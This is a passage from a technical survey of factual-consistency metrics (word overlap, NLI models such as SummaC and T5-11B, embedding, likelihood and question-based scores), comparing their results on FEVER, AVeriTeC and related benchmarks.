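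BEGIN is the only dataset on which token F1 scores above 80. It contains replies from two dialogue systems, each given a Wikipedia passage to draw on. Some of the inconsistent replies are off topic, and others are generic enough to fit any conversation, so they share few words with the passage. Token F1 averages 0.553 for supported replies and 0.207 for unsupported ones, compared with 0.276 and 0.258 for supported and unsupported FEVER claims. On BEGIN, token F1 outperformed all three of the metrics that did best across *TRUE* as a whole. It can evidently detect replies that ignore their source, but FEVER claims almost never have this problem.

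### Is the compared text to blame?

Ye, Simpson and Santos Rodriguez (2024), in *Using Similarity to Evaluate Factual Consistency in Summaries*, argue that similarity is underrated. In their view, earlier studies were wrong to compare summaries with a human-written reference, and to do so in pieces of the wrong size, usually single words. They tested this on nine datasets of news summaries, using the same metrics to compare each summary with the reference and with the source article. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count shared single words and bigrams, respectively. BERTScore matches words by the similarity of their numerical representations instead of their spelling.

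| Metric | Balanced accuracy against the reference | Balanced accuracy against the source |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 49.1% | 63.8% |
| ROUGE-2 | 31.8% | 70.6% |
| ROUGE-L | 49.1% | 67.4% |
| BERTScore | 50.0% | 75.9% |
| SBERTScore | 49.9% | 77.9% |

SBERTScore is their own metric. A trained model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The metric finds the closest source sentence for each summary sentence, measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, and averages the results:

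$$\text{SBERTScore} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\;\max_{d \in D}\;\cos(s, d)$$

Here $S$ is the set of sentences in the summary and $D$ is the set of sentences in the source. This precision version did better than the recall version (64.4%) and the F1 version (70.3%), which is consistent with recall penalizing short summaries.

The results support the first half of the argument well. Every metric improved by at least 14 points when it compared summaries with the source instead of the reference. The 31.8% for ROUGE-2 is suspicious because accepting every summary would score 50%, but the other rows show the same pattern.

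The evidence about the size of the text units is weaker. With the same embedding model, moving from words to sentences raised balanced accuracy only from 76.7% to 77.9%. Other choices lowered accuracy sharply, to 57.6% when the model embedded the whole article at once, which cut off the end of 46% of the articles, and to 51.2% when the metric averaged each text's sentence embeddings before comparing them.

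The 77.9% also overstates SBERTScore's accuracy because it pools articles from two collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. SBERTScore reached 72.0% and 60.5% on the separate collections. A pooled score can exceed both because errors are much more common in XSum summaries, so a metric can gain simply by telling the two kinds of summary apart. When the nine datasets are scored separately, SBERTScore's balanced accuracy averages about 68%. Its competitors' scores also fall, so it stays competitive with some of them, but its absolute accuracy is modest. Pooling may also have helped ROUGE-L in *TRUE*, where it has an AUC of 80.1 on a dataset that mixes the two collections, but 67.1 and 52.9 on two smaller datasets that keep them apart.

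Neither remedy can make word counting work on FEVER, because *TRUE* already compared the claims with the grounding text, and FEVER's claims and evidence are already a sentence or a few sentences long. It is unknown whether SBERTScore would do better there, because Ye and colleagues tested it only on news summaries. XSum is probably the best guide, since most of its summaries are a single sentence, like FEVER claims. SBERTScore did poorly on XSum, and Ye and colleagues suspect this is because a single sentence leaves nothing to average.

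In a test with invented sentences, the starting sentence was about liking rainy days because they are relaxing. SBERTScore gave 0.975 to a paraphrase, 0.720 to a negated version and 0.701 to a sentence about listening to music on rainy days. Ye and colleagues count it as a failure that the negation scored no lower than the unrelated sentence. This would not matter in a yes-or-no consistency test, because both sentences are inconsistent with the original and both scored well below the paraphrase. BERTScore did worse, giving the paraphrase 0.988 and the negation 0.984. But the test used only four sentences, and Ye and colleagues concede that high similarity does not guarantee consistency.

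### Word matching in the AVeriTeC competitions

Word matching was also still used to score the evidence that fact-checking systems retrieve. In the 2024 AVeriTeC competition, as in FEVER's, a correct verdict counted only if the system had also found good enough evidence. The organizers could not check this by looking up sentence numbers, because AVeriTeC's evidence comes from the web, where the same fact may appear on many pages. Instead, they compared each system's evidence with a human-made reference, the evidence that annotators had collected, rather than with a grounding text (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*).

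They used METEOR, a translation metric from 2005 that also matches words with the same stem and listed synonyms. It gives recall nine times the weight of precision and lowers the score when the matching words are scattered:

$$\text{METEOR} = \frac{10PR}{R+9P}\left(1-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matches}}\right)^{3}\right)$$

In METEOR, a chunk is an unbroken run of matching words. The systems' evidence and the reference evidence were both mostly question-answer pairs. An algorithm paired each reference item with at most one submitted item to maximize the total METEOR score, then divided this total by the number of reference items. The organizers call the result Hungarian METEOR, after the pairing algorithm. A claim whose evidence scored below 0.25 received no credit, even if the verdict was correct.

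Thirteen of the competing teams then rated samples of each other's evidence, which gave 278 usable ratings. The correlation between Hungarian METEOR and the human ratings was 0.005 for coverage (how much of the reference evidence the system had found) and 0.008 for relevance to the claim. The highest correlation, for repetition, was 0.117. Teams also noticed that they could raise their score by repeating a question, since each copy could be paired with a different reference item. When the organizers added two duplicates of every question to their baseline system, its evidence score rose by 2 points.

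Schlichtkrull and colleagues give examples of overlap scores that were too high and too low. One claim was that a new teacher in the UK earned £21,500 in 2010 and £22,000 in 2018. A system submitted those figures as evidence and scored highly because its wording resembled the reference, although the reference gives £21,588 and £23,720. The human rater also missed the discrepancy and gave full marks for coverage. For a claim that foreign journalists in China work freely, another system found evidence of surveillance and harassment. A rater gave this evidence the top mark on all five scales, but its overlap score was low because it was longer than the reference and used different words.

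Part of the failure came from the pairing step rather than from word matching itself. Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Ev2R*, tested several metrics against human ratings from the same competition. Without the pairing, METEOR had a correlation of 0.229 with coverage ratings, and BLEU had 0.236. Their own method, Ev2R, reached 0.321 with GPT-4o. The gap between METEOR and Ev2R was wider for relevance, where their correlations were 0.062 and 0.297.

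Ev2R has two parts. In the first, a large language model splits the retrieved and reference evidence into atomic facts and checks whether each fact is supported by the other set. Precision is the share of retrieved facts that are supported, and recall is the share of reference facts that are supported. The second part's score is the probability that a smaller trained model assigns to the correct verdict, given the claim and the retrieved evidence. The final score is the average of this probability and the F1 from the first part.

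Akhtar and colleagues also altered evidence to see how the scores changed. Replacing words with synonyms cut the BLEU score by 52% and the ROUGE score by 37%, although the meaning stayed the same. METEOR, which uses a list of synonyms, lost only 8%, and Ev2R's precision and recall lost about 11%. On FEVER, they tested whether each metric's scores for pairs of annotated evidence sets correlated with whether both sets led to the same verdict. The correlations for ROUGE-L, BLEU and METEOR were within about 0.01 of zero, against 0.366 for Ev2R with GPT-4o. Ev2R had an advantage in this comparison because its second part was given the correct verdict and had FEVER in its training data.

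For the next competition, the organizers replaced METEOR with the recall from Ev2R's first part, so that systems weren't penalized for adding useful background (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025, *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*). This recall score correlated with human ratings at about 0.40 for coverage and 0.24 for relevance. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the raters and systems differed from those of 2024.

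The 2026 competition, on claims that combine text and images, kept Ev2R and ran it on Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. It also used Ev2R instead of ROUGE-1 to score the systems' written justifications. In *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of 0.31 between the automatic scores and human ratings of coverage, compared with 0.50 between the ratings of two humans. For the winning team, the correlation between automatic scores and human ratings was only 0.06. That team submitted only text as evidence. Raters often considered this sufficient, but the automatic score compared it with references that sometimes included the claim's image.

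## Natural language inference: does the source entail the claim?

Counting shared words ranks the false claim about Telemundo above the true one about Aristotle. Natural language inference (NLI) models account for meaning because they are trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The best NLI models do far better on FEVER claims than any method that counts shared words.

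### From three probabilities to one score

The metric gives the model the grounding text *D* as the premise and the claim *c* as the hypothesis. The model returns three probabilities that add up to 1: $p_e$ for entailment, $p_n$ for neutral (the premise leaves the hypothesis open) and $p_c$ for contradiction. The usual score is the first of them:

$$M(D, c) = p_e(D, c)$$

With invented probabilities, three FEVER claims might come out like this:

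| Claim | FEVER label | $p_e$ | $p_n$ | $p_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle spent time in Athens | Supported | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Telemundo is an English-language network | Refuted | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| "Beautiful" reached number two in 2003 (the text gives no year) | NotEnoughInfo | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

An NLI model's score is not a reliable estimate of the chance that the source supports the claim. Glover, Fancellu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries* that NLI models are generally not well calibrated, so a score of 0.6 need not mean that 60% of such claims are supported.

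### What merging neutral and contradiction loses

A yes-or-no metric merges neutral and contradiction because in both cases the text doesn't support the claim. The Telemundo and "Beautiful" claims therefore both score 0.02. An editor would want to correct the Telemundo claim, which conflicts with its source, and find a better source for the "Beautiful" claim, which may be true.

Merging the neutral and contradiction classes also discards information about which low scores are reliable. In *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023) found that their NLI model gave about 2,700 consistent examples an entailment probability near zero. It classed almost all of them as neutral. When it predicted a contradiction, the example was nearly always inconsistent. A high contradiction probability was therefore a more reliable sign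 of an error than a low entailment probability.

To use this information, Steen and colleagues scored each example by $p_e - p_c$, which runs from −1 to 1. In the invented example, the Telemundo claim gets −0.93 and the "Beautiful" claim −0.01. The change raised the average AUC on nine of *TRUE*'s datasets by 1.9 points. Most of the gain came from two dialogue datasets, where AUC rose by 9.1 and 6.5 points. On the other seven, AUC changed by between −1.1 and +1.2 points.

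Steen and colleagues left out FEVER because their model had trained on part of it. On FEVER, subtracting the contradiction score from the entailment score could help only by separating Refuted claims from supported claims that the model wrongly classes as neutral. Ranking Refuted claims below NotEnoughInfo claims does not improve the result of a yes-or-no test, which counts both as unsupported.

### Whole documents or single sentences

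The first attempts to check summaries with NLI models went badly. *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models* (Barrantes and Herudek, 2020) revisited a 2019 test with 373 source sentences, each paired with a correct and an incorrect summary sentence. The 2019 models gave the correct one the higher entailment probability in 57% to 68% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. RoBERTa, a newer model, reached 78.6% after training on MNLI, a standard set of sentence pairs from many genres, and 82.6% after further training on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a harder dataset. Better models explain more of the improvement than better data. The remaining errors could still be serious. In one source sentence, a man called Saleh says that a masked militant appears in several videos, but RoBERTa strongly favoured a summary saying that Saleh appears in them.

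Checking a summary against a whole article is harder. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) give an example of a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence is not supported by the document. When they fed both full texts to an NLI model, it gave an entailment probability of 0.91. When they paired each document sentence with each summary sentence, the unsupported sentence never scored above 0.04. They attribute this to NLI models being trained mainly on pairs of single sentences and coping poorly with longer input.

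SummaC therefore splits both texts. For *M* source sentences and *N* summary sentences, it runs the NLI model on all *M* × *N* pairs. It then keeps the highest score for each summary sentence and averages these maxima:

$$\text{SummaC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\;\max_{i}\;p_e(D_i, S_j)$$

Here $D_i$ is a source sentence and $S_j$ a summary sentence. Suppose there are three source sentences and two summary sentences:

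| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| **Maximum** | **0.92** | **0.30** |

The two maxima average 0.61, so the summary passes a threshold of 0.5 even though its second sentence has little support. If the metric used the lower maximum instead of the average, the summary would score 0.30 and fail.

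The minimum is closer to the definition of consistency, under which one unsupported fact makes a text inconsistent. *TRUE* suggests using it to catch small errors in otherwise accurate texts, which the best metrics missed in 21 of 180 examples that its authors read. But on their six sets of news summaries, Laban and colleagues got a balanced accuracy of 72.1% with the average and 68.8% with the minimum.

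One likely reason is that a single NLI error can decide the verdict when the minimum is used. If the model wrongly gives a low score to one supported sentence in ten, and its errors are independent, a fully consistent three-sentence summary fails 27% of the time. The ranking can change with a different model and procedure. Glover and colleagues quote scores of 73.5% for the minimum and 73.3% for the average with SENTLI, a similar method.

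This choice makes no difference for FEVER, because a claim is one sentence and so has only one maximum. The step before it, taking the best single evidence sentence, does matter. It works when one sentence settles the claim, but not when two sentences must be combined to settle it.

The second version of SummaC learns how to combine the scores. For each summary sentence, it counts how many source sentences have scores in each of 50 equal ranges between 0 and 1. A small layer with 50 weights turns these counts into one number, and the metric averages the numbers across summary sentences. Laban and colleagues learned the weights from 10,000 artificial examples. They wanted the metric to rely less on the single highest score, which may be an NLI error. Balanced accuracy on the news summaries rose to 74.4%.

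### How much splitting helps

The benefit of splitting depends on the NLI model. With a model trained only on MNLI, Laban and colleagues raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3% by comparing sentence pairs instead of whole texts and taking the average of maxima. With a model also trained on VitaminC, both methods gave 72.1%, and comparing the whole document with one summary sentence at a time gave 73.1%.

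Glover and colleagues confirmed this pattern with the same NLI model and their own code:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document | Whole summary | 72.3% |
| One source sentence | One summary sentence | 75.1% |
| Best few source sentences, joined | One summary sentence | 76.1% |
| Whole document | One summary sentence | 76.4% |

Splitting the summary into sentences helped, but splitting the source slightly reduced accuracy. Cutting the summary sentences into smaller units gave no further gain. Keeping the source whole did not help every NLI model, and its advantage disappeared on one of the datasets when Glover and colleagues measured correlation with graded human scores.

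These results suggest that a good NLI model can take FEVER evidence, usually a few sentences long, as a single premise. XSum summaries are mostly one sentence long, like FEVER claims, and in the same comparison, checking them against the whole document also scored higher than checking them against single source sentences (69.8% versus 65.6%).

### Which score SummaC computes

By default, the released code differs from the paper's formula above. In the copy included in the software library RL4LMs, the metric subtracts the highest contradiction probability from the highest entailment probability for each summary sentence, then averages the differences.

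The example on tingofurro's *SummaC* GitHub page fits this reading. A two-sentence summary of a text about Mars scores 0.877. Adding the unsupported sentence that the region is "ideal for future missions" lowers the score to 0.582. The added sentence must have scored about −0.008 for the average to fall that far, which is impossible for a probability. The example also shows the weakness of averaging, since the summary with the unsupported sentence still passes a threshold of 0.5.

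In tests by Glover and colleagues, scoring sentence pairs by entailment alone gave 75.1%, while subtracting contradiction gave 69.0%. The published figure of 72.1% matches neither. Glover and colleagues attribute the mismatch to thresholds tuned on the test set, and Laban and colleagues confirmed to them that they had done this tuning. Such tuning normally raises a score, so the published figure probably comes from the version with subtraction.

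Subtracting contradiction hurt here but helped Steen and colleagues, probably because the NLI model was given sentence pairs here. An article of 33 sentences gives the model 33 chances to predict a contradiction, mostly with sentences about something else, and NLI models often predict contradictions for irrelevant text. One false alarm is enough to lower the score. Steen and colleagues instead gave the model the whole grounding text at once. When Glover and colleagues did this with the source document, subtraction reduced performance by only 0.6 points rather than 6.1.

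### Adversarial NLI and the results on TRUE

The strongest single NLI metric in *TRUE* scores each claim against the whole grounding text at once. Honovich and colleagues trained T5-11B, a language model with 11 billion parameters, on ANLI and used its entailment probability as the score.

Nie and colleagues built ANLI by having people try to fool a model. An annotator received a short passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis that fitted the label, and saw the model's probabilities. If the model predicted the target label, the annotator tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people then checked the examples that had fooled the model. In one example, the passage describes melee weapons as being for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The model wrongly predicted that this entails the hypothesis that melee weapons are good for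 both ranged and hand-to-hand combat.

After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new examples and repeated the process. The share of attempts that produced a confirmed error fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second, and was 8.6% in the third, which included harder kinds of text. The resulting training set has 162,865 examples, including many that the model answered correctly.

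ANLI resembles FEVER more than older NLI datasets do. Its passages have several sentences and come largely from Wikipedia, and its hypotheses often turn on one detail. The results on *TRUE* reflect this (AUC; the average covers the nine datasets other than FEVER and VitaminC):

| Dataset | T5-11B trained on ANLI | SummaC, average of maxima | SummaC, learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 93.2 | 93.2 (overlap) | 86.7 (overlap) |
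| VitaminC | 88.3 | 97.9 (overlap) | 97.5 (overlap) |
| FRANK (news summaries) | 89.4 | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| MNBM (XSum summaries) | 77.9 | 71.3 | 67.2 |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 86.4 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| DialFact (dialogue) | 77.7 | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| Q² (dialogue) | 72.7 | 77.4 | 77.5 |
| **Average of nine** | **81.5** | **81.4** | **80.0** |

On FEVER, T5-11B is about 41 points ahead of token F1, the best of the word-overlap metrics there.

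The learned version of SummaC, which did better on news summaries in its own paper, does worse here, especially on FEVER. Its 50 weights were learned from news articles with dozens of sentences, so they may not suit a claim with only a few evidence sentences, where most of the 50 counts are zero.

Model size matters, but less than these results suggest. A smaller T5 trained on the same data averaged 76.8, which is 4.7 points below T5-11B. Steen and colleagues reached 83.2 with a model of 350 million parameters, about a thirtieth the size of T5-11B. Besides subtracting the contradiction score from the entailment score, they trained the model to ignore stock conversational phrases and averaged its scores over 15 runs, each with different parts of the network switched off at random. With a single run, the model still averaged 82.7.

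### When the training data contains the test

Two metrics score 93.2 on FEVER, but the scores are not equivalent because only SummaC's NLI model was trained on VitaminC, which includes some FEVER examples. *TRUE* therefore strikes out SummaC's scores on both datasets.

The VitaminC results give a rough idea of how much such overlap can help. SummaC beats T5-11B by 9.6 points on VitaminC, although the two are level on average elsewhere. SummaC has no such lead on FEVER, perhaps because only part of VitaminC comes from FEVER, or because a score of 93 is already near the maximum possible when some labels are wrong.

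T5-11B was not trained on FEVER for this test, but its training data includes ANLI, which is not fully independent of FEVER. In ANLI's second and third rounds, annotators wrote examples to fool models that had been trained on FEVER. These examples therefore concentrate on errors that remain after training on FEVER, and training on them exposes a model to closely related material.

NLI models are now commonly trained on FEVER data directly. *Revisiting NLI* (2025) uses a widely available NLI model to compare answers with reference answers. The paper lists 885,242 training pairs from 33 datasets for this model, including ANLI and the NLI version of FEVER. SummaC's code also offers a model with "fever" in its name. A high FEVER score from such a model shows that it has learned FEVER's format, but is little evidence of how well it judges other claims.

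### Why FEVER suits this family

Even without overlap, FEVER resembles the data NLI models train on. Bekoulis and colleagues class fact verification as an NLI task, but note that an NLI model needs the evidence in advance, which a consistency test supplies. FEVER's three labels then correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral. People wrote short statements specifically for both kinds of dataset, often by changing one detail.

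FEVER also lacks long grounding texts and personal remarks, both of which cause trouble for NLI metrics. In *TRUE*, the three best metrics all got worse when the grounding text exceeded 200 tokens, and FEVER's evidence averages 59. Steen and colleagues give an example of a personal remark, in which a chatbot correctly compares American pancakes to Scotch ones but adds that it loves them. The reply counts as consistent because opinions are exempt, but the source does not entail that the chatbot loves pancakes. Such replies help explain why T5-11B scores 20 points lower on the Q² dialogue data than on FEVER.

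### Sentences written by language models

Later tests on the output of large language models are much less favourable. *MiniCheck* compares metrics on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets with mostly model-written claims. One of them, REVEAL, consists of steps from models' reasoning, which people checked against Wikipedia passages. The figures are balanced accuracies:

| Checker | Average of ten datasets | REVEAL only |
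|---|---|---|
| T5-11B trained on several NLI datasets | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| Flan-T5 (770 million parameters) trained on ANLI | 61.4% | 77.5% |
| SummaC, learned | 62.1% | 67.7% |
| SummaC, average of maxima | 67.9% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 87.8% |

Balanced accuracy and AUC are different measures, so the drop from 93.2 to 61.0 overstates the decline. The REVEAL column is a fairer comparison because it uses the same measure and, in the first row, the same model. T5-11B nearly matches GPT-4 on short statements about Wikipedia, but falls 14 points behind on average. Tuning the threshold for each dataset gave similar results, so the fixed threshold is not the main cause.

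Tang and colleagues argue that such checkers fail to consider every fact in a claim and struggle to reason across several sentences of the source. Splitting claims into atomic facts, which should fix the first problem, raised the score of SummaC's average-of-maxima version by only 1.2 points and lowered that of the learned version by 3.3. The training data seems to matter more. A Flan-T5 of the same size scored 74.7% after training on 21,000 ANLI examples and 14,000 artificial ones written for this task. Because NLI models had limited success on summaries, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) likewise created new training data in *TrueTeacher*, using a large language model to label 1.4 million examples.

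Smaller studies since then have also found that NLI models perform poorly on this kind of text. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) compared model outputs with researchers' labels for 80 claims that a language model had extracted from longer answers. An NLI model's outputs differed from the labels on 32 claims in one configuration and 12 in another, while GPT-4o's differed on 5 with a suitable prompt.

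*Faithful by Design* (2026) used an NLI metric to score clinical trial summaries from three language models, 600 from each. The mean entailment scores were only 0.16 to 0.25, so a threshold of 0.5 would probably reject most summaries. The study takes these scores to mean that most sentences have weak support in the source. But on 51 summaries that people also rated, the metric's correlation with the ratings was only 0.304. The low scores may therefore partly reflect rewording that the NLI model failed to match with the source.

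NLI models also make the opposite mistake of accepting claims that the source doesn't entail. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026), an NLI model concluded from "The sales associate accused the girl of stealing" that the girl steals. It also treated weather that a man only expected as having occurred. Such errors matter in news summaries, where dropping "police said" can present an allegation as fact. FEVER is a poor test for these errors because its guidelines excluded hedges and reported speech from the claims.

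NLI models still have an advantage on cost. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) added increasing numbers of errors to answers and checked whether each metric's score fell accordingly. One method used an open-weight language model to split the answer into sentences and an NLI model to classify them. Its scores did not always correlate most strongly with the number of errors, but it detected the errors well and cost less to run than a similar method built on GPT-4o mini.

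## Scoring by embeddings, likelihoods and generated questions

Besides entailment metrics, researchers between 2019 and 2021 built metrics that use trained models to measure how close two texts are in meaning, how probable the claim is given the source, or whether the claim and source give the same answers to a set of questions. On FEVER, the similarity and probability metrics do only somewhat better than word overlap, but the best question-based metric comes close to the NLI models.

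### Similar words: BERTScore and BLEURT

BERTScore replaces exact word matching with a comparison of embeddings. BERT, a language model from 2018, turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding sentence. For each token in the claim, BERTScore finds the token in the other text with the most similar embedding, then averages these similarities:

$$P_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i=1}^{|c|}\;\max_{j}\;\mathbf{c}_i^{\top}\mathbf{d}_j$$

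$\mathbf{c}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$ are the embeddings of a claim token and a source token, scaled to length 1 so that their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. This formula gives precision. Recall starts from the source tokens instead, and F1 combines the two.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed *BERTScore* to compare a translation or image caption with a human-written reference and to recognize paraphrases. BLEU can miss these. If the reference is "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". Zhang and colleagues generally recommend F1, but *TRUE* uses precision because it did better in preliminary tests and does not penalize a claim for leaving out most of the source.

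In practice, BERTScore values fall in a small part of their possible range, and even unrelated sentences can score highly. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version. They average the scores of a million random sentence pairs to get a baseline *b*, then convert each score *s* to (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change their order, so it doesn't affect AUC.

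BLEURT also takes two texts, but a trained model produces the score directly. *BLEURT* (2020) starts from BERT and adds two rounds of training. The first uses pairs made of a Wikipedia sentence and an altered copy. The alterations include dropping words, having BERT fill in blanks, and translating the sentence into another language and back (*Evaluation of Question Answering Systems*, 2022). The second round teaches the model to predict human ratings of how well a text matches its reference. A short, true claim that omits most of its evidence is a poor match in this sense, which probably hurts BLEURT on FEVER.

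### Probable words: BARTScore

Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, treat evaluation as a text generation problem. BART is a language model that reads one text and writes another, token by token. BARTScore doesn't let it write freely. Instead, it takes the probability that BART gives to each token of the existing claim, given the source and the claim's earlier tokens, and averages the logarithms:

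$$\text{BARTScore}(D, c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(c_t \mid c_1,\dots,c_{t-1}, D)$$

*N* is the number of tokens in the claim. Scores are never above zero, and a score closer to zero means a more probable claim. Yuan and colleagues tried giving rare words more weight and ignoring very common ones, but neither worked better than equal weights.

A likelihood score depends on which text is conditioned on the other. Yuan and colleagues measure faithfulness by the probability of the output given the source. *Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction* (2023), which scores corrected claims against evidence, describes the reverse calculation, the probability of the evidence given the claim. This penalizes a claim for every detail of the evidence that the claim omits.

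### Why one wrong name barely matters

On FEVER, *TRUE* reports an AUC of 63.3 for BERTScore, 59.5 for BLEURT and 64.1 for BARTScore, compared with 51.8 for token F1. An example with invented numbers shows why the scores are so low. Suppose an eight-token claim closely follows its source. In a false version, one name is wrong. In a true paraphrase, every word fits the source slightly less well:

| Claim | Similarity of each token | BERTScore | Probability of each token | BARTScore |
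|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the source, true | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| One wrong name | seven at 0.95, one at 0.80 | 0.93 | seven at 0.5, one at 0.01 | −1.18 |
| Paraphrase, true | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.3 | −1.20 |

Both metrics rank the false claim above the true paraphrase. BERTScore penalizes the wrong name only slightly because names of the same kind appear in similar contexts and so have similar embeddings. The names of two basketball teams, for instance, have similar embeddings even if only one team won. BARTScore penalizes the improbable name more, but unexpected wording can lower a true claim's score just as much.

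In *TRUE*, BERTScore trails the NLI metrics by about 30 points on FEVER, even though its embeddings come from a model already trained on NLI. The embeddings may contain information about entailment, but matching tokens one by one makes poor use of it.

### Learning from artificial errors: FactCC and CTC

A metric can also learn from examples of errors. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, generated training examples by rule from single sentences in news articles. To get consistent claims, they kept the sentences unchanged or translated them into another language and back. To get inconsistent ones, they added or removed a negation, or swapped a name, pronoun or number, such as changing a lien of $12.6 million to $3.45 million. They also repeated or deleted random words so that the model would tolerate clumsy writing.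 The resulting metric, FactCC, is a BERT classifier that labels a sentence as consistent or inconsistent with an article.

On 503 labelled sentences from summarization models, FactCC had a balanced accuracy of 74.15%. The same BERT model trained on FEVER reached only 52.07%, so learning to judge FEVER claims hardly helped with news summaries. FactCC also does poorly on FEVER, with an AUC of 61.9 in *TRUE*, although FEVER's annotators also produced false claims by substitution and negation.

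Two features of FactCC's training data may explain this. Its replacement names and numbers come from the same article, so the examples do not train it to detect details that the source never mentions, as in many NotEnoughInfo claims. Its consistent examples also stay close to one source sentence, whereas a supported FEVER claim may condense several. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) argues more generally that rules cannot imitate every type of error.

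CTC does much better, with an AUC of 84.8 on FEVER. Its name comes from *Compression, Transduction, and Creation* (2021), which evaluates generated text by how well its information aligns with that of another text. In the version that *TRUE* tested, a BERT model scores whether the grounding text supports each token of the claim, and the metric averages these scores. The errors in the model's training data are words that BART generated, so no one has to label them by hand.

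CTC also averages over tokens, so its result shows that averaging alone does not explain BERTScore's failure on short claims. The two metrics score each token differently. CTC's model learns to give invented words low scores, while BERTScore gives a low score to any word without a close match. With a perfect tagger, one invented word in eight would lower the score by an eighth, and a true paraphrase would not lower it at all.

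### Four steps from claim to score

Question-based metrics compare particular facts instead of whole texts. The FEVER claim that Telemundo is an English-language television network, whose evidence calls it an American Spanish-language one, might go through the four steps like this:

| Step | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick an answer span in the claim | an English-language television network | Telemundo |
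| 2. Generate a question with that answer | What is Telemundo? | What is an English-language television network? |
| 3. Answer it from the source | an American Spanish-language terrestrial television network | no answer |
| 4. Compare the two answers | contradiction, 0 | no answer, 0 |

The claim scores 0. Step 4 compares only the answers, so a wrong detail has a large effect even if the claim's other words match the source. A user can also see why the claim scored 0 by reading the question and comparing the answers.

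The method depends on every step working. If the answering model returned "Telemundo" despite the word "English-language" in the second question, the answers would match and the claim would score 0.5.

Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, measured the difference in sensitivity by inserting errors into human-written summaries of BBC articles. They compared BERTScore with FEQA, an early question-based metric, among others. Both scores below are out of 100, and the last row gives the score of a random summary of something else:

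| Summary | BERTScore | FEQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.76 | 27.87 |
| Up to one wrong entity | 83.53 | 23.20 |
| Up to three wrong entities | 83.21 | 15.81 |
| Unrelated | 80.08 | 1.18 |

One wrong entity moves BERTScore 6% of the way from its score for the original summary to its score for the unrelated one, and moves FEQA 17% of the way. Errors that do not involve entities move FEQA only 3% of the way and BERTScore 5%. FEQA's questions are mostly about names and noun phrases, so it can miss a changed verb or negation.

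FEQA's greater sensitivity to planted errors did not make it more accurate on real ones. On 250 model-written summaries, its scores had a correlation of 0.04 with the level of error, whereas a good metric would have a strongly negative correlation. BERTScore's correlation was −0.17, which is in the right direction but weak. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that question-based metrics depend heavily on how the questions are generated.

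### Q² and QuestEval

Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021) developed *Q²* for chatbots that draw on Wikipedia. It uses named entities and noun phrases as answer spans. To check each question, Q² first answers it from the chatbot's reply and discards it if the answer differs from the original span. It also drops questions about "I" or "you", since personal remarks need no support.

Earlier metrics made the comparison in step 4 by counting shared words. In the Telemundo example, the two descriptions share "television" and "network", so the false claim would get partial credit. Q² instead gives identical answers a score of 1 and passes the rest to an NLI model, with the question included for context. Entailment scores 1, and a contradiction or a missing answer scores 0. Q² falls back on word overlap only if the model returns "neutral". The final score is the average over all questions.

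In one test, a chatbot wrote that giant pandas "are reliant on vulnerable species", while its source called the panda a "conservation reliant vulnerable species". Nearly all the important words match, but the question "What are they reliant on?" scored 0 because the answer in the source was "conservation", not "vulnerable species".

At a threshold of 0.5, Q² correctly classified 77.3% of 600 labelled replies, half of which were consistent with their source. Accuracy was 73.1% when Q² compared answers by word overlap, and 65.3% when its NLI model was applied to the whole reply instead. That model was trained on pairs of short sentences, which may explain why it worked better on short answers than on full passages. Q² could not generate a usable question for about 20% of randomly chosen replies, and in such cases it relies on the NLI model alone.

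Q² has an AUC of 88.4 on FEVER in *TRUE*, the highest of any metric outside the NLI family. *TRUE* tests a new version of Q² that generates questions, answers them and compares the answers using T5-11B, which the strongest NLI metric also uses. The original Q² uses much smaller models and might score lower.

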